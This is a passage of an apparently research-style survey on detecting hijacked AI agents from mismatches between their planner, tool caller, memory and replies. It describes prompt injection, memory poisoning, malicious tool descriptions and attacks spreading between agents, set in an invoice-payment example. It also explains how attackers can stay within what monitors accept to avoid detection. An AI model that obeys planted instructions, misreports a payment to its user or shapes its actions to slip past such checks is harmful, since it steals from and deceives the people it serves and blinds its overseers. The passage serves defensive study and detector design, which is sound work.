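# Inconsistencies between an AI agent's modules as evidence that it has been hijacked

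## How a modular agent works and how it is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching files, reading a mailbox, sending a payment or changing a calendar. The model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, gives it a planner, tools and a memory, turns some of its text into actions, and calls it repeatedly until the task is complete. A module is a part of the scaffold with its own role and input. The usual modules are the planner, the tool caller and the memory, and some systems add more agents that share the work.

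Attackers can take over a modular agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Often they influence only one module, at least at first, and its behaviour may then stop matching what the other modules planned, reported or stored. Security researchers have begun to use these mismatches to detect hijacking. How well this works depends a good deal on how separate the modules are and what the attacker wants.

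### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Alder Ltd. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, and writes a short plan to find the invoice, read it, send the payment and note the payee for next time. The tool caller turns the first steps into tool calls. A tool call is a request to run an outside function, made up of a tool name and arguments, such as `read_file("alder-march.txt")`. The scaffold runs the function and puts the result, here the text of the invoice, into the model's input. The tool caller now has an amount and an account number, so it requests `send_payment(account, amount)`. After the bank confirms the payment, the memory module stores Alder's account number and the model writes a reply to the user. The recorded sequence of reasoning, calls and results is the run's trajectory.

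Real scaffolds are less neatly divided into modules. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on a single loop, in which the model writes down a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. Such a loop needs no separate planner, and the plan may just be a few sentences the model wrote earlier in the same conversation.

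Modules with separate names are often the same language model called with different prompts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that the agents in most multi-agent frameworks share one base model and differ only in their prompts, their tools and their place in the workflow. They also share a lot of text, such as the task description and intermediate reasoning. The paper also sketches a proof that one model in one conversation can reproduce such a workflow exactly if the tools behave deterministically, the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history, and the randomness in the model's output is either absent or shared.

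When two modules run on the same model, planted text that sways one will probably sway the other if it reads the same text. Agreement between a planner and a tool caller is therefore weaker evidence that the agent has not been hijacked than it would be if the two were independent. This applies less fully to Rombaut's sample, where 10 of the 13 coding agents send some of their work to a second model, mostly to save money. But a second model offers little protection if it reads the same planted text and has similar weaknesses.

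### How attackers get in

Language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Scaffolds tend to make this worse. They typically put tool results back into the model's input without marking how far to trust them (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). For example, an invoice from a stranger ends up next to the user's request.

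Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In the Alder case, someone who can alter the invoice adds a line addressed to any AI assistant that opens the file. Such attacks have worked against commercial products as well as in laboratories.

Memory poisoning plants false or malicious entries in the agent's stored memory, where they can mislead later runs. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares the two attacks with two forms of cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites: "reflected", where malicious code takes effect in the one request that carries it, and "stored", where the site keeps the code and serves it to later visitors. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) cites a poisoning attack called AgentPoison that worked with fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned and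 left the agent's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

Attackers can also hijack an agent through its tool descriptions. A tool's supplier writes the description that tells the model what the tool does, and a malicious supplier can put instructions there. Lotfi and Karim also describe the "rug pull", in which a server that users already trust swaps a harmless description for a malicious one, and many client programs never recheck the description. The planner reads these descriptions before it writes a plan, so the attack can corrupt the plan itself.

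Finally, one agent can pass an attack on to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies this with CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's sequence of actions in advance. An orchestrating agent copied planted text from a website into the instruction it wrote for a sub-agent that handles Slack messages. The sub-agent trusted the instruction and built the attacker's action into its own plan. Every successful attack on the version that protected each agent separately took this form. These attacks stopped working once website content travelled between agents in a separate data channel. A sub-agent hijacked this way follows its own plan exactly, so the mismatch appears only when that plan is compared with the user's original request.

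An agent that reads planted text has been exposed. It is compromised, or hijacked, when at least one module acts for the attacker's goal. Exposure often does not lead to compromise. When Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, fed planted instructions to an agent based on GPT-4, it carried out about 24% of them. Ordinary logs often cannot distinguish exposure from compromise. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a log in which an agent retrieves a web page and later sends an email. The log does not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. An inconsistency between modules might reveal compromise, whereas a filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions detects exposure.

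### Four outcomes of one invoice

Suppose Alder's March invoice does contain planted text and the agent acts on it. What the other modules could detect depends on what the text makes the agent do.

| Outcome | What the agent does | Which modules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sends the user's contact list to the attacker in an email that nobody planned | Tool caller and planner |
| B | Makes the planned payment, but to the attacker's account | Tool caller and planner if the plan named the account; otherwise possibly none |
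| C | Pays Alder correctly, then tells the user that the payment failed | Final reply and tool result |
| D | Pays Alder correctly, but stores a false account number that misdirects April's payment | Memory and the March payment record; in April, memory and the new invoice |

Outcome A is the easiest to catch. Gong and Deng (2026) call it function hijacking in *PlanGuard*: the agent calls a tool that the user's request does not imply, and comparing tool names with those in the plan is enough to reveal it. This check can miss the attack when the user's task requires the same tool. If the user had also asked the agent to email Alder a receipt, the plan would contain the email tool and the names would match. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's.

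Outcome B, which Gong and Deng call argument hijacking, is harder. Plans often leave arguments blank because their values aren't available yet. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and then email the schedule to the user's boss. Planted text in the calendar cannot add a tool call to the fixed plan, but it can change the body of the email. The Alder plan has the same gap. If it reads "take the account number from the invoice and pay", the attacker's number fills the blank just as Alder's would, and the planner, the tool caller and the invoice are all consistent. The attacker can do this by replacing the digits on the invoice, without planting an instruction.

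A disagreement appears in B only if something other than the invoice holds the right number, such as the user's request or a memory of February's payment. Examining the payment alone will not help much because, as *AgentSentry* (2026) notes, the same action can legitimately continue the user's request or result from outside content. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) illustrates this by pairing attack tasks from two benchmarks with routine situations in which a user would ask for the same thing, such as a password change after a leak.

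Outcome C involves no misuse of tools, and several defences deliberately exclude it. Gong and Deng cover only unauthorised tool use because they consider it more likely to do irreversible damage, and *AttriGuard* (2026) examines tool calls but ignores the free text of the reply. The false report about Alder's payment contradicts the bank's confirmation, so a check of replies against tool results could find it. Such a check would miss falsehoods that contradict nothing in the other modules. For example, one attack in AgentDojo makes a travel agent tell the user to visit a particular hotel because it is "incredibly gorgeous", and no other module holds a fact that would confirm or refute this.

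Outcome D takes place over two runs. Chu observes that in such attacks the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the later use looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. In April the planner takes the false number from memory and the tool caller uses it, so plan and action match. The only mismatch is between the memory and April's invoice. The same mismatch appears in outcome B, where the memory was right and the invoice was wrong, and it would also appear if Alder had simply changed banks.

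### Signatures and references

An inconsistency signature is a specific, checkable mismatch between modules that is more likely when the agent is compromised than when it is not. For example, an investigator can check whether the tool caller used an email tool that the plan does not contain, whereas "the agent behaved strangely" is too vague to check. The definition compares likelihoods because uncompromised agents are inconsistent too.

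Every signature needs a reference, which is whatever a module's behaviour is compared with: an earlier plan, a second run of the same task, other memories, other agents or the agent's past behaviour. A clean reference is one produced without access to anything the attacker could have written. Gong and Deng's isolated planner shows how to build one. They write it as

S_ref = P(I, T),

where P is the planner, I is the user's instruction, T is the set of tool definitions, and S_ref is the resulting set of permitted actions, each with a tool name and arguments. The planner never sees retrieved content, so nothing in Alder's invoice can reach it.

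But how clean a reference is depends on the attack. A malicious tool description would enter this planner through T, and a planner that also consulted memory would inherit the false account number in outcome D. Isolation also limits what the planner can detect. A planner without access to the invoice has no access to the account named in it, which is why B can go undetected. But the attacker may have written some of the information that would make a reference more useful.

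"Inconsistency signature" is not a settled term, and papers on the subject use several others. Gong and Deng speak of consistency verification. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, define task drift as a model's deviation, harmful or not, from the user's original instructions under the influence of outside text. *AttriGuard* uses causal attribution, which means determining whether the user's request or outside content caused a tool call. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, also use that term, and apply the word "signature" to the moment when the request no longer decisively supports an action and a piece of untrusted text has taken over. These ideas overlap but are not identical. Task drift, for instance, can occur within a single model, without any disagreement between modules.

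### The benchmarks and the measures

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two collections of test cases. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to give 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 steal data. Each test starts partway through a task, as if the agent had already called the right tool. The agent receives a result containing the planted text, and the test checks what it does next. A data theft attack succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker.

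In InjecAgent, the attacker's goal always requires tools other than the one the user's request calls for. The benchmark therefore covers only outcome A, in a form suited to comparison with a plan. A defence could score perfectly on it and still miss every case of B, C and D. InjecAgent also doesn't test the agent's own planning, because it supplies the first step.

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is closer to a working agent. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), and the agent must choose its own tools over several steps. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting (27 goals across the four settings), which gives 629 attack cases. Software checks the final state of the simulated world to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were each achieved. One banking task is nearly the same as the Alder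 example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker wants money sent elsewhere.

The benchmark has changed since 2024. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal in version 1.2.1, and the increase is entirely in the office setting. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark, contributed new data-theft tasks to that setting, which probably explains at least part of the increase. Results from different versions are not strictly comparable.

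It also has flaws that matter for studying inconsistencies between modules. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in the bill-paying task the planted text overwrote the details of the bill, so an agent could not have completed the task even if it resisted the attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for using fixed attack templates regardless of the task. *AgentDrift* (2026) points out that both benchmarks output only success rates, not the step at which the agent was hijacked. A researcher would want to know that step when testing whether an inconsistency appeared in time.

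The attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers count it in different ways. Zhan and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent's output made no sense. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, from relaxed success, which includes botched attempts. The distinction matters because a compromised agent can still fail to complete the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a two-part attack, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data, in which the agent often completed only one part and the benchmark recorded no success.

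An attack success rate can also be low because few actions are carried out. *Render Before Reading* reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off payments whose details were unclear. The experimenters then told it to act without asking for clarification, to reduce such delays. Similarly, a defence that blocks every action would reduce the rate to zero without detecting anything.

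Checking the false positive rate avoids that mistake. This is the share of harmless runs, or of harmless actions, that a detector flags, and the two rates can differ greatly. If a detector flags 1% of harmless actions and each harmless run contains 20 actions, about 18% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

AUROC applies to detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC may still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would choose. An agent that pays invoices all day would need a threshold that produces very few false alarms.

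## When an inconsistency is evidence of compromise: the theory

The case for treating a mismatch between modules as a sign of hijacking rests on four premises:

1. A hijack changes what some module does.
2. Another module, or a record it left earlier, stays unchanged.
3. A program or a person can check the relation between the two.
4. Uncompromised agents rarely break that relation.

All four premises plausibly hold for outcome A of the Alder example. The planted text makes the tool caller send an email, but the planner wrote its plan before anything opened the invoice. Software can compare the tool names in the plan and the call, and an agent paying a bill seldom emails out a contact list unless it has been hijacked. Any of the premises can fail if the attacker has a different goal or the agent has a different design.

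### Where the premises fail

Some hijacks cause no visible change until the harmful step. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tested five language models in 950 runs. Most runs included planted text with a unique code, which let software track the text from module to module. In one scenario, the agent reads a poisoned research note from memory, emails the requested report to the user's supervisor, and then emails a second report to the attacker. Wang measured how much the wording of each step differed from the task description, from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common). With GPT-4o-mini, the first two steps scored 0.571 and 0.747 in attacked runs and 0.563 and 0.714 in clean ones, too close to tell the runs apart. The email to the attacker scored 0.868. This check could therefore have detected the attack only at the harmful step. Checking the outcome would have revealed nothing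 wrong, because the supervisor received the report. In outcome B, even the harmful step may look normal.

When an attack changes every module, it is usually because the modules share a context, meaning they read the same text. If the planner revises its plan after the agent opens the invoice, the planted text can change both the plan and the action, and the two will still agree.

Planted text can also spread through memory. In another of Wang's scenarios, one agent summarised a poisoned web page into a shared memory and a second agent read the summary. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the planted text passed through the summary and produced the attacker's email in all eight runs of each. This happened in 3 of 20 runs with GPT-5-mini, while in 40 runs with two Claude models the text never passed through the summary. The samples are small and the attacks were undisguised, but the results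 suggest that having its own name and prompt doesn't guarantee that a second module is unaffected. Whether it is affected depends on the model and on the channel between the modules.

Some relations are easy to check. If a plan allows one report, for example, counting the calls that send reports would catch a second. In Wang's tests, hijacked runs of GPT-4o-mini made 1.26 such calls on average, compared with 0.57 in clean runs. But there is no simple rule for checking whether the body of an email serves the user. Developers can ask another language model to judge this, which introduces that model's errors, or train a detector on recorded runs.

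A trained detector may learn something other than the intended relation. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki trained a detector on the full text of runs from the AgentDrift benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on other runs from that benchmark, but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the wording characteristic of each category of AgentDrift run, which came from the way the data was generated.

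The last premise fails because competent agents depart from their plans for good reasons. The invoice may be in a different folder, the bank may ask for an extra confirmation, or Alder may really have changed banks. How often uncompromised agents break a given relation must be measured, and small differences in that rate greatly change the probability that an alarm indicates a compromise.

### The same argument for Unix programs

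Security researchers made a similar argument long before language models. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for signs of intrusion in a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They slid a short window along the program's calls during normal use and recorded which calls followed which, and at what distance. They then compared new runs with this record and counted the pairs of calls that were not in it.

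They mainly studied sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied test messages through it, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six calls, only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record. Sendmail's normal behaviour was much more regular than they had expected. With a window of 11 calls, three kinds of successful attack produced mismatches in between 0.3% and 5.3% of the comparisons.

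Forrest and colleagues explicitly assume that a program's system calls are locally consistent in normal operation and that exploiting a security hole produces some unusual short sequence of calls. They were optimistic about normal consistency because most programs' code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An AI agent's scaffold may also be fixed code, but the model chooses the tool calls as it goes and may handle the same request differently on two occasions. Their reason for expecting few false alarms therefore doesn't carry over to AI agents.

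Even so, their method had trouble telling harmless oddities from attacks. When two email accounts forwarded messages to each other in a loop, 2.3% of the comparisons were mismatches, compared with 0.3% in one successful attack and 1.7% in one of the four runs of another. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also have flagged the loop.

The method also ignored the arguments of system calls, which is like checking that an agent's plan contained `send_payment` without checking the account. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss any intrusion in which the program made only its normal calls, and any intruder using another user's account.

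### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a check flags a run. Write H for "an attacker has hijacked this run" and F for "the check flags this run". Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, is

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)].

The left side is the odds of a hijack given the alarm. The first factor on the right is the odds before the alarm, which depend only on the base rate, or how common hijacks are. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, the share of hijacked runs that the check flags divided by the share of clean runs that it flags. An inconsistency signature has a likelihood ratio above 1 by definition, but the ratio must be far above 1 for the signature to be useful when hijacks are rare.

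In an invented case, attackers hijack 1 run in 1,000, and a check flags 90% of hijacked runs and 1.5% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.015 = 60. A flag raises the odds of a hijack from 1:999 to 60:999, so about 5.7% of alarms are real. If the check instead flags 27% of clean runs, the ratio falls to 3.3 and only about 0.3% of alarms are real. The table repeats the calculation for a million runs and adds a third case in which half the alarms are real.

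| Clean runs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 900 | about 900 | about 50% |
| 1.5% | 900 | about 15,000 | about 5.7% |
| 27% | 900 | about 270,000 | about 0.3% |

Improving the detection rate would barely help. If the check in the middle row caught every hijack, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 5.7% to 6.3%. Halving its false alarms instead would raise that share to almost 11%.

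The 27% figure is plausible. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. It flagged between 4% and 31% of the runs without a hijack, depending on the benchmark and the language model used.

The 1.5% in the middle row is a share of runs. If it were a share of actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run of 20 actions, with independent errors, would be

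1 − (1 − 0.015)^20 ≈ 0.26.

That would put the check near the bottom row of the table. In practice errors probably cluster, since an agent that departs from its plan once may well do so again. The share of runs affected would then be lower. Researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting both counts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests detectors that screen tool outputs for planted instructions. It reports the share of harmless outputs flagged and, for one of its test sets, also the share of tasks with at least one flagged output.

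Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. He also noted that it was unsettled how much data a detector should examine before an intrusion counts as missed. Choosing between actions and runs as the unit of analysis raises a version of that question.

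Tests of agent detectors can easily hide the problem. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold fixed on the training data, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, and 0.4% if they hijacked 0.1%. The share of real alarms also depends on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", which are difficult to distinguish from attacks.

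*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives similar figures for two detectors that look for planted instructions in text. When injections fall from 1 in 10 texts to 1 in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real falls from 89% to 7.0% for one detector and from 81% to 3.8% for the other. The same arithmetic applies to detecting compromise, although these detectors look only for exposure.

The main unknown is the base rate of successful hijacks. Abbasi and colleagues describe them as probably "a small and unknown share" of an organisation's sessions, so the 1 in 1,000 used here is only a guess. An operator can still calculate how likely an alarm is to indicate a real hijack under several assumed base rates.

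A check can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the middle row, an alarm raises the probability of a hijack from 0.1% to 5.7%, which may well justify asking the user to confirm a payment, but hardly justifies shutting the agent down or sending each case to a security team. Axelsson worried that staff would learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, and users who see too many confirmation requests might learn to ignore those too.

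The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the same case, a run without an alarm has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hijacked, but the chance was already only 1 in 1,000 before the check.

### When several checks are better than one

One remedy is to combine checks, such as comparing the action with the plan, the account number with memory, and the reply with the tool results. If two checks have independent errors, both among hijacked runs and among clean ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two checks like the one in the middle row would have a combined ratio of 60 × 60 = 3,600, and a run that set off both would have a 78% chance of being hijacked.

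If their errors are related, the second ratio has to take the first alarm into account:

P(F₂ | F₁, H) / P(F₂ | F₁, not H).

Suppose the second check still flags 90% of hijacked runs, but also flags 30% of the clean runs that set off the first. Its ratio then falls from 60 to 3, and the chance of a hijack after both alarms is about 15%. This can easily happen. If Alder has changed banks, the new invoice won't match the agent's memory or the record of February's payment, so both alarms will go off for the same harmless reason.

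The classic evidence on independence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voting rule compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran all of them on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases with two or more failures.

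The students had worked separately but made some of the same mistakes. For instance, the specification called for comparing angles, but four students compared the cosines instead, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later repetition with AI supports the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running various models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. When these were run on a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case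 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had programs vote in groups of three, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. An extra check is less useful when its errors are related to those of the other checks, but it often still helps.

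Independence between checks is also hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming it for systems in which failures must be extremely rare. Security checks on agents need not meet the standards of life-critical software, but an operator who claims that two checks almost never fail together faces a similar difficulty, because measuring such rare joint failures would take a great many test cases.

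An operator who acts on an alarm from either of two checks will have more false alarms than with one check, but will miss an attack only when both checks miss it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often this happens, using 560 proposed agent actions that a safe system should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

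This suggests that a different kind of check may add more than another of the same kind. Yang does not claim to have established independence, and the statistical uncertainty is large because only 7 of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the judge. A check can also miss many harmful actions even if its errors are independent. The rules were much weaker outside the area for which their developers had written them, missing 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and software infrastructure.

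Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes they were worth as

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The task had nothing to do with security, so the exact number may not transfer. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found related errors across models, with stronger correlations between accurate models and between those that share a developer or a base architecture.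 A planner, a tool caller and a monitor that all run on one model are an extreme case of this.

Even a reliable disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and switched the signals to red if their results differed. Stopping the trains was safe whichever program had failed. An agent can also hold a payment when the account in its memory differs from the one on the invoice, but it can't tell from the mismatch alone which account belongs to Alder. To find out, it needs a third source, preferably one the attacker could not have influenced, such as a phone call to a number the user already had.

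### Attackers who stay consistent

The calculations so far have treated the detection rate as fixed, but it depends on what the attacker chooses to do. An attacker who stays within the expected relation sets off no alarm, however accurately the check detects departures from it. The value of a check therefore depends on how much harm a hijacked agent can do while remaining consistent.

Let C be the set of behaviours that the check accepts, and let h(b) be the harm done by behaviour b. The worst harm that the check allows is then the maximum of h(b) over all b in C. If Alder's plan specifies only "send a payment", C includes sending the user's whole balance to a stranger. If the plan fixes the payee but not the amount, C still includes overpaying Alder. If it fixes both, this payment can do little harm. Checks against these three plans could have identical detection rates on a benchmark whose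 attacks all use an unplanned tool.

Narrowing C leaves more legitimate behaviour outside it. Forrest and colleagues described the same trade-off for Unix programs, where defining normal behaviour too narrowly causes false alarms and defining it too broadly misses intrusions. Restricting an agent to a fixed payee works well if it pays a regular supplier, but badly if its job is to pay new ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated most published prompt-injection defences, including many that performed well against fixed attacks. Yang did not test against such attackers, and warns operators not to rely on the two checks' near-independent errors for protection against an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

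If attackers learned to avoid the check in the middle row so well that it flagged only 1% of hijacked runs, while it still flagged 1.5% of clean ones, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 0.67, and an alarm would be slight evidence that the agent had not been hijacked. A limit on harm holds up better when attackers adapt, provided that software outside their control enforces it. If the agent can pay only Alder's known account, an attacker cannot redirect the money by making the run look normal.

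## How often uncompromised agents are inconsistent

Agents often depart from their own plans and stated reasons even when nobody is attacking them. The rate depends heavily on what a check compares, from under 2% of decisions in one experiment to more than half of cases in another. If a check flags a share f of clean runs, its likelihood ratio for hijacking cannot exceed 1/f, so a mismatch that appears in half of all clean runs has a ratio of at most 2.

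### What the 13.2% figure counts

One frequently repeated figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Six experts studied 150 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and listed 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled 1,642 runs. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two of the 14 failures bear directly on inconsistency. The paper puts reasoning-action mismatch, in which the agent does something other than what its reasoning called for, at 13.2%, and task derailment, in which it drifts away from the assigned task, at 7.4%.

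It is tempting to read 13.2% as the share of runs with a mismatch, but the 14 percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all the failures that o1 labelled. If o1 labels each kind of failure at most once per run, then

share of runs with a mismatch = 13.2% × average number of failures per run.

If runs averaged one failure each, such inconsistencies would appear in 13.2% of runs, and if they averaged three, in about 40%. Anyone can count the affected runs directly, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* has public labels recording whether each type of failure is present in each of 1,242 runs from seven frameworks.

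Cemri and colleagues also report rates per run, with a reasoning-action mismatch in 8.3% to 10% of successful runs and 15% to 16.7% of failed ones. A check that flagged these mismatches could have a likelihood ratio of at most about 12 if all clean runs succeeded, and less if some failed. The mismatch isn't a strong sign of ordinary failure either, since it is only 1.5 to 2 times as common in failed runs. But because of this difference, a researcher who tests a detector and takes clean runs only from completed tasks will probably underestimate its false positive rate.

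Later papers have repeated these numbers more often than remeasured them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reprints the shares of the three broad categories from an earlier version of the study, which differ somewhat from the final ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) present all 14 percentages as rates across their own runs, but the numbers almost exactly match those of Cemri and colleagues. One is the share for ignoring another agent's input, although Jha and colleagues studied agents that work alone. These numbers also appear to be reprinted, so the 13.2% in both papers should count as one measurement.

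Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley have since applied the same taxonomy to 310 runs in which agents using three different models diagnosed faults in computer systems. They found an average of 2.6 kinds of failure per run for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. If reasoning-action mismatches again made up 13.2% of failures, they would have appeared in about a third of Gemini's runs and 70% of GPT-OSS-120B's. This is only an illustration, because the share probably differs between systems. But Jha and colleagues, who report counts for the same three models and probably the same runs, found that reasoning-action mismatch is one of the two most common failures. In the Berkeley team's account of the work, Cemri, Pan and Stoica class it among the failures that tend to be fatal to a run.

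False positive rates are hard to get from failure taxonomies, which are designed to explain why runs go wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its design does not capture every issue in correct runs. The labels also don't separate attacks from accidents. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for multi-agent software, links task derailment to prompt injection, memory poisoning and ordinary hallucination, and reasoning-action mismatch to memory poisoning and hallucination. This mapping is conceptual and gives no likelihood ratio, but it shows why an investigator could not learn much from the label alone.

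### What an agent announces and what it calls

"Reasoning-action mismatch" covers several things that a security check should distinguish. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model classify the relation between the text an agent wrote and the tool calls around it into one of five categories. Suppose the agent in the Alder example writes "I will read the March invoice".

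| Category | What the agent then does |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Reads the March invoice |
| Wrong tool | Searches the mailbox instead |
| Wrong parameter | Reads the April invoice |
| Omitted call | Never reads an invoice |
| Undeclared call | Sends an email that nothing in its text or the earlier conversation explains |

The mismatch to look for is an undeclared call in outcome A and a wrong parameter in outcome B. It would be very useful to know how often clean agents produce each, but the paper reports no rates for the categories, either by model or overall. Yang and colleagues scored how similar each of 18 configurations was to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether some models had learned their habits from others. Two models that made the same kind of mistake would get a high score, so the scores don't measure how consistent any model is.

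The instructions to the judging model list cases that look like mismatches but aren't. An agent may announce a call, think further and only then make it. It may announce two calls and make them in order, so the second seems late. It may also make an unannounced call because of something the user said several turns earlier. A check that only compared each sentence with the next call would flag all of these. Judges also disagree with each other. When Yang and colleagues had two language models score the same 50 comparisons for similarity on a five-point scale, the models gave the same score in 46% of cases, though they were within one point of each other in 94%. Some of the inconsistency that any such study reports will be the judge's error.

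### Steps left out and calls added

Agents follow their stated plans less reliably than their announcements about the next call, at least in long investigations. Jha and colleagues report that agents diagnosing faults in cloud systems abandoned their stated plans in over 50% of cases. This was true of both o4-mini and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. If each case is one run, a check that flagged every abandoned plan would flag over half of uncompromised runs, so its likelihood ratio would be below 2.

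Jha and colleagues attribute the abandonment to agents leaving outdated steps in the plan, forgetting earlier steps as the conversation grows, or settling on a cause too early and skipping the rest. All three would mostly produce omissions. A security check could ignore omissions and flag only calls that are not in the plan. It would miss an attack that makes an agent skip a safeguard, such as asking the user to confirm a payment, but would still catch outcome A.

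Unplanned calls are common too, however. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it carry the task out. Separately, they gave the model the task and the tools and recorded what it called. The first answer is much like the plan of an isolated planner, which also sees only the request and the available tools. Li and colleagues scored both answers by their overlap with the tools that the task really required:

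J(X, R) = |X ∩ R| / |X ∪ R|,

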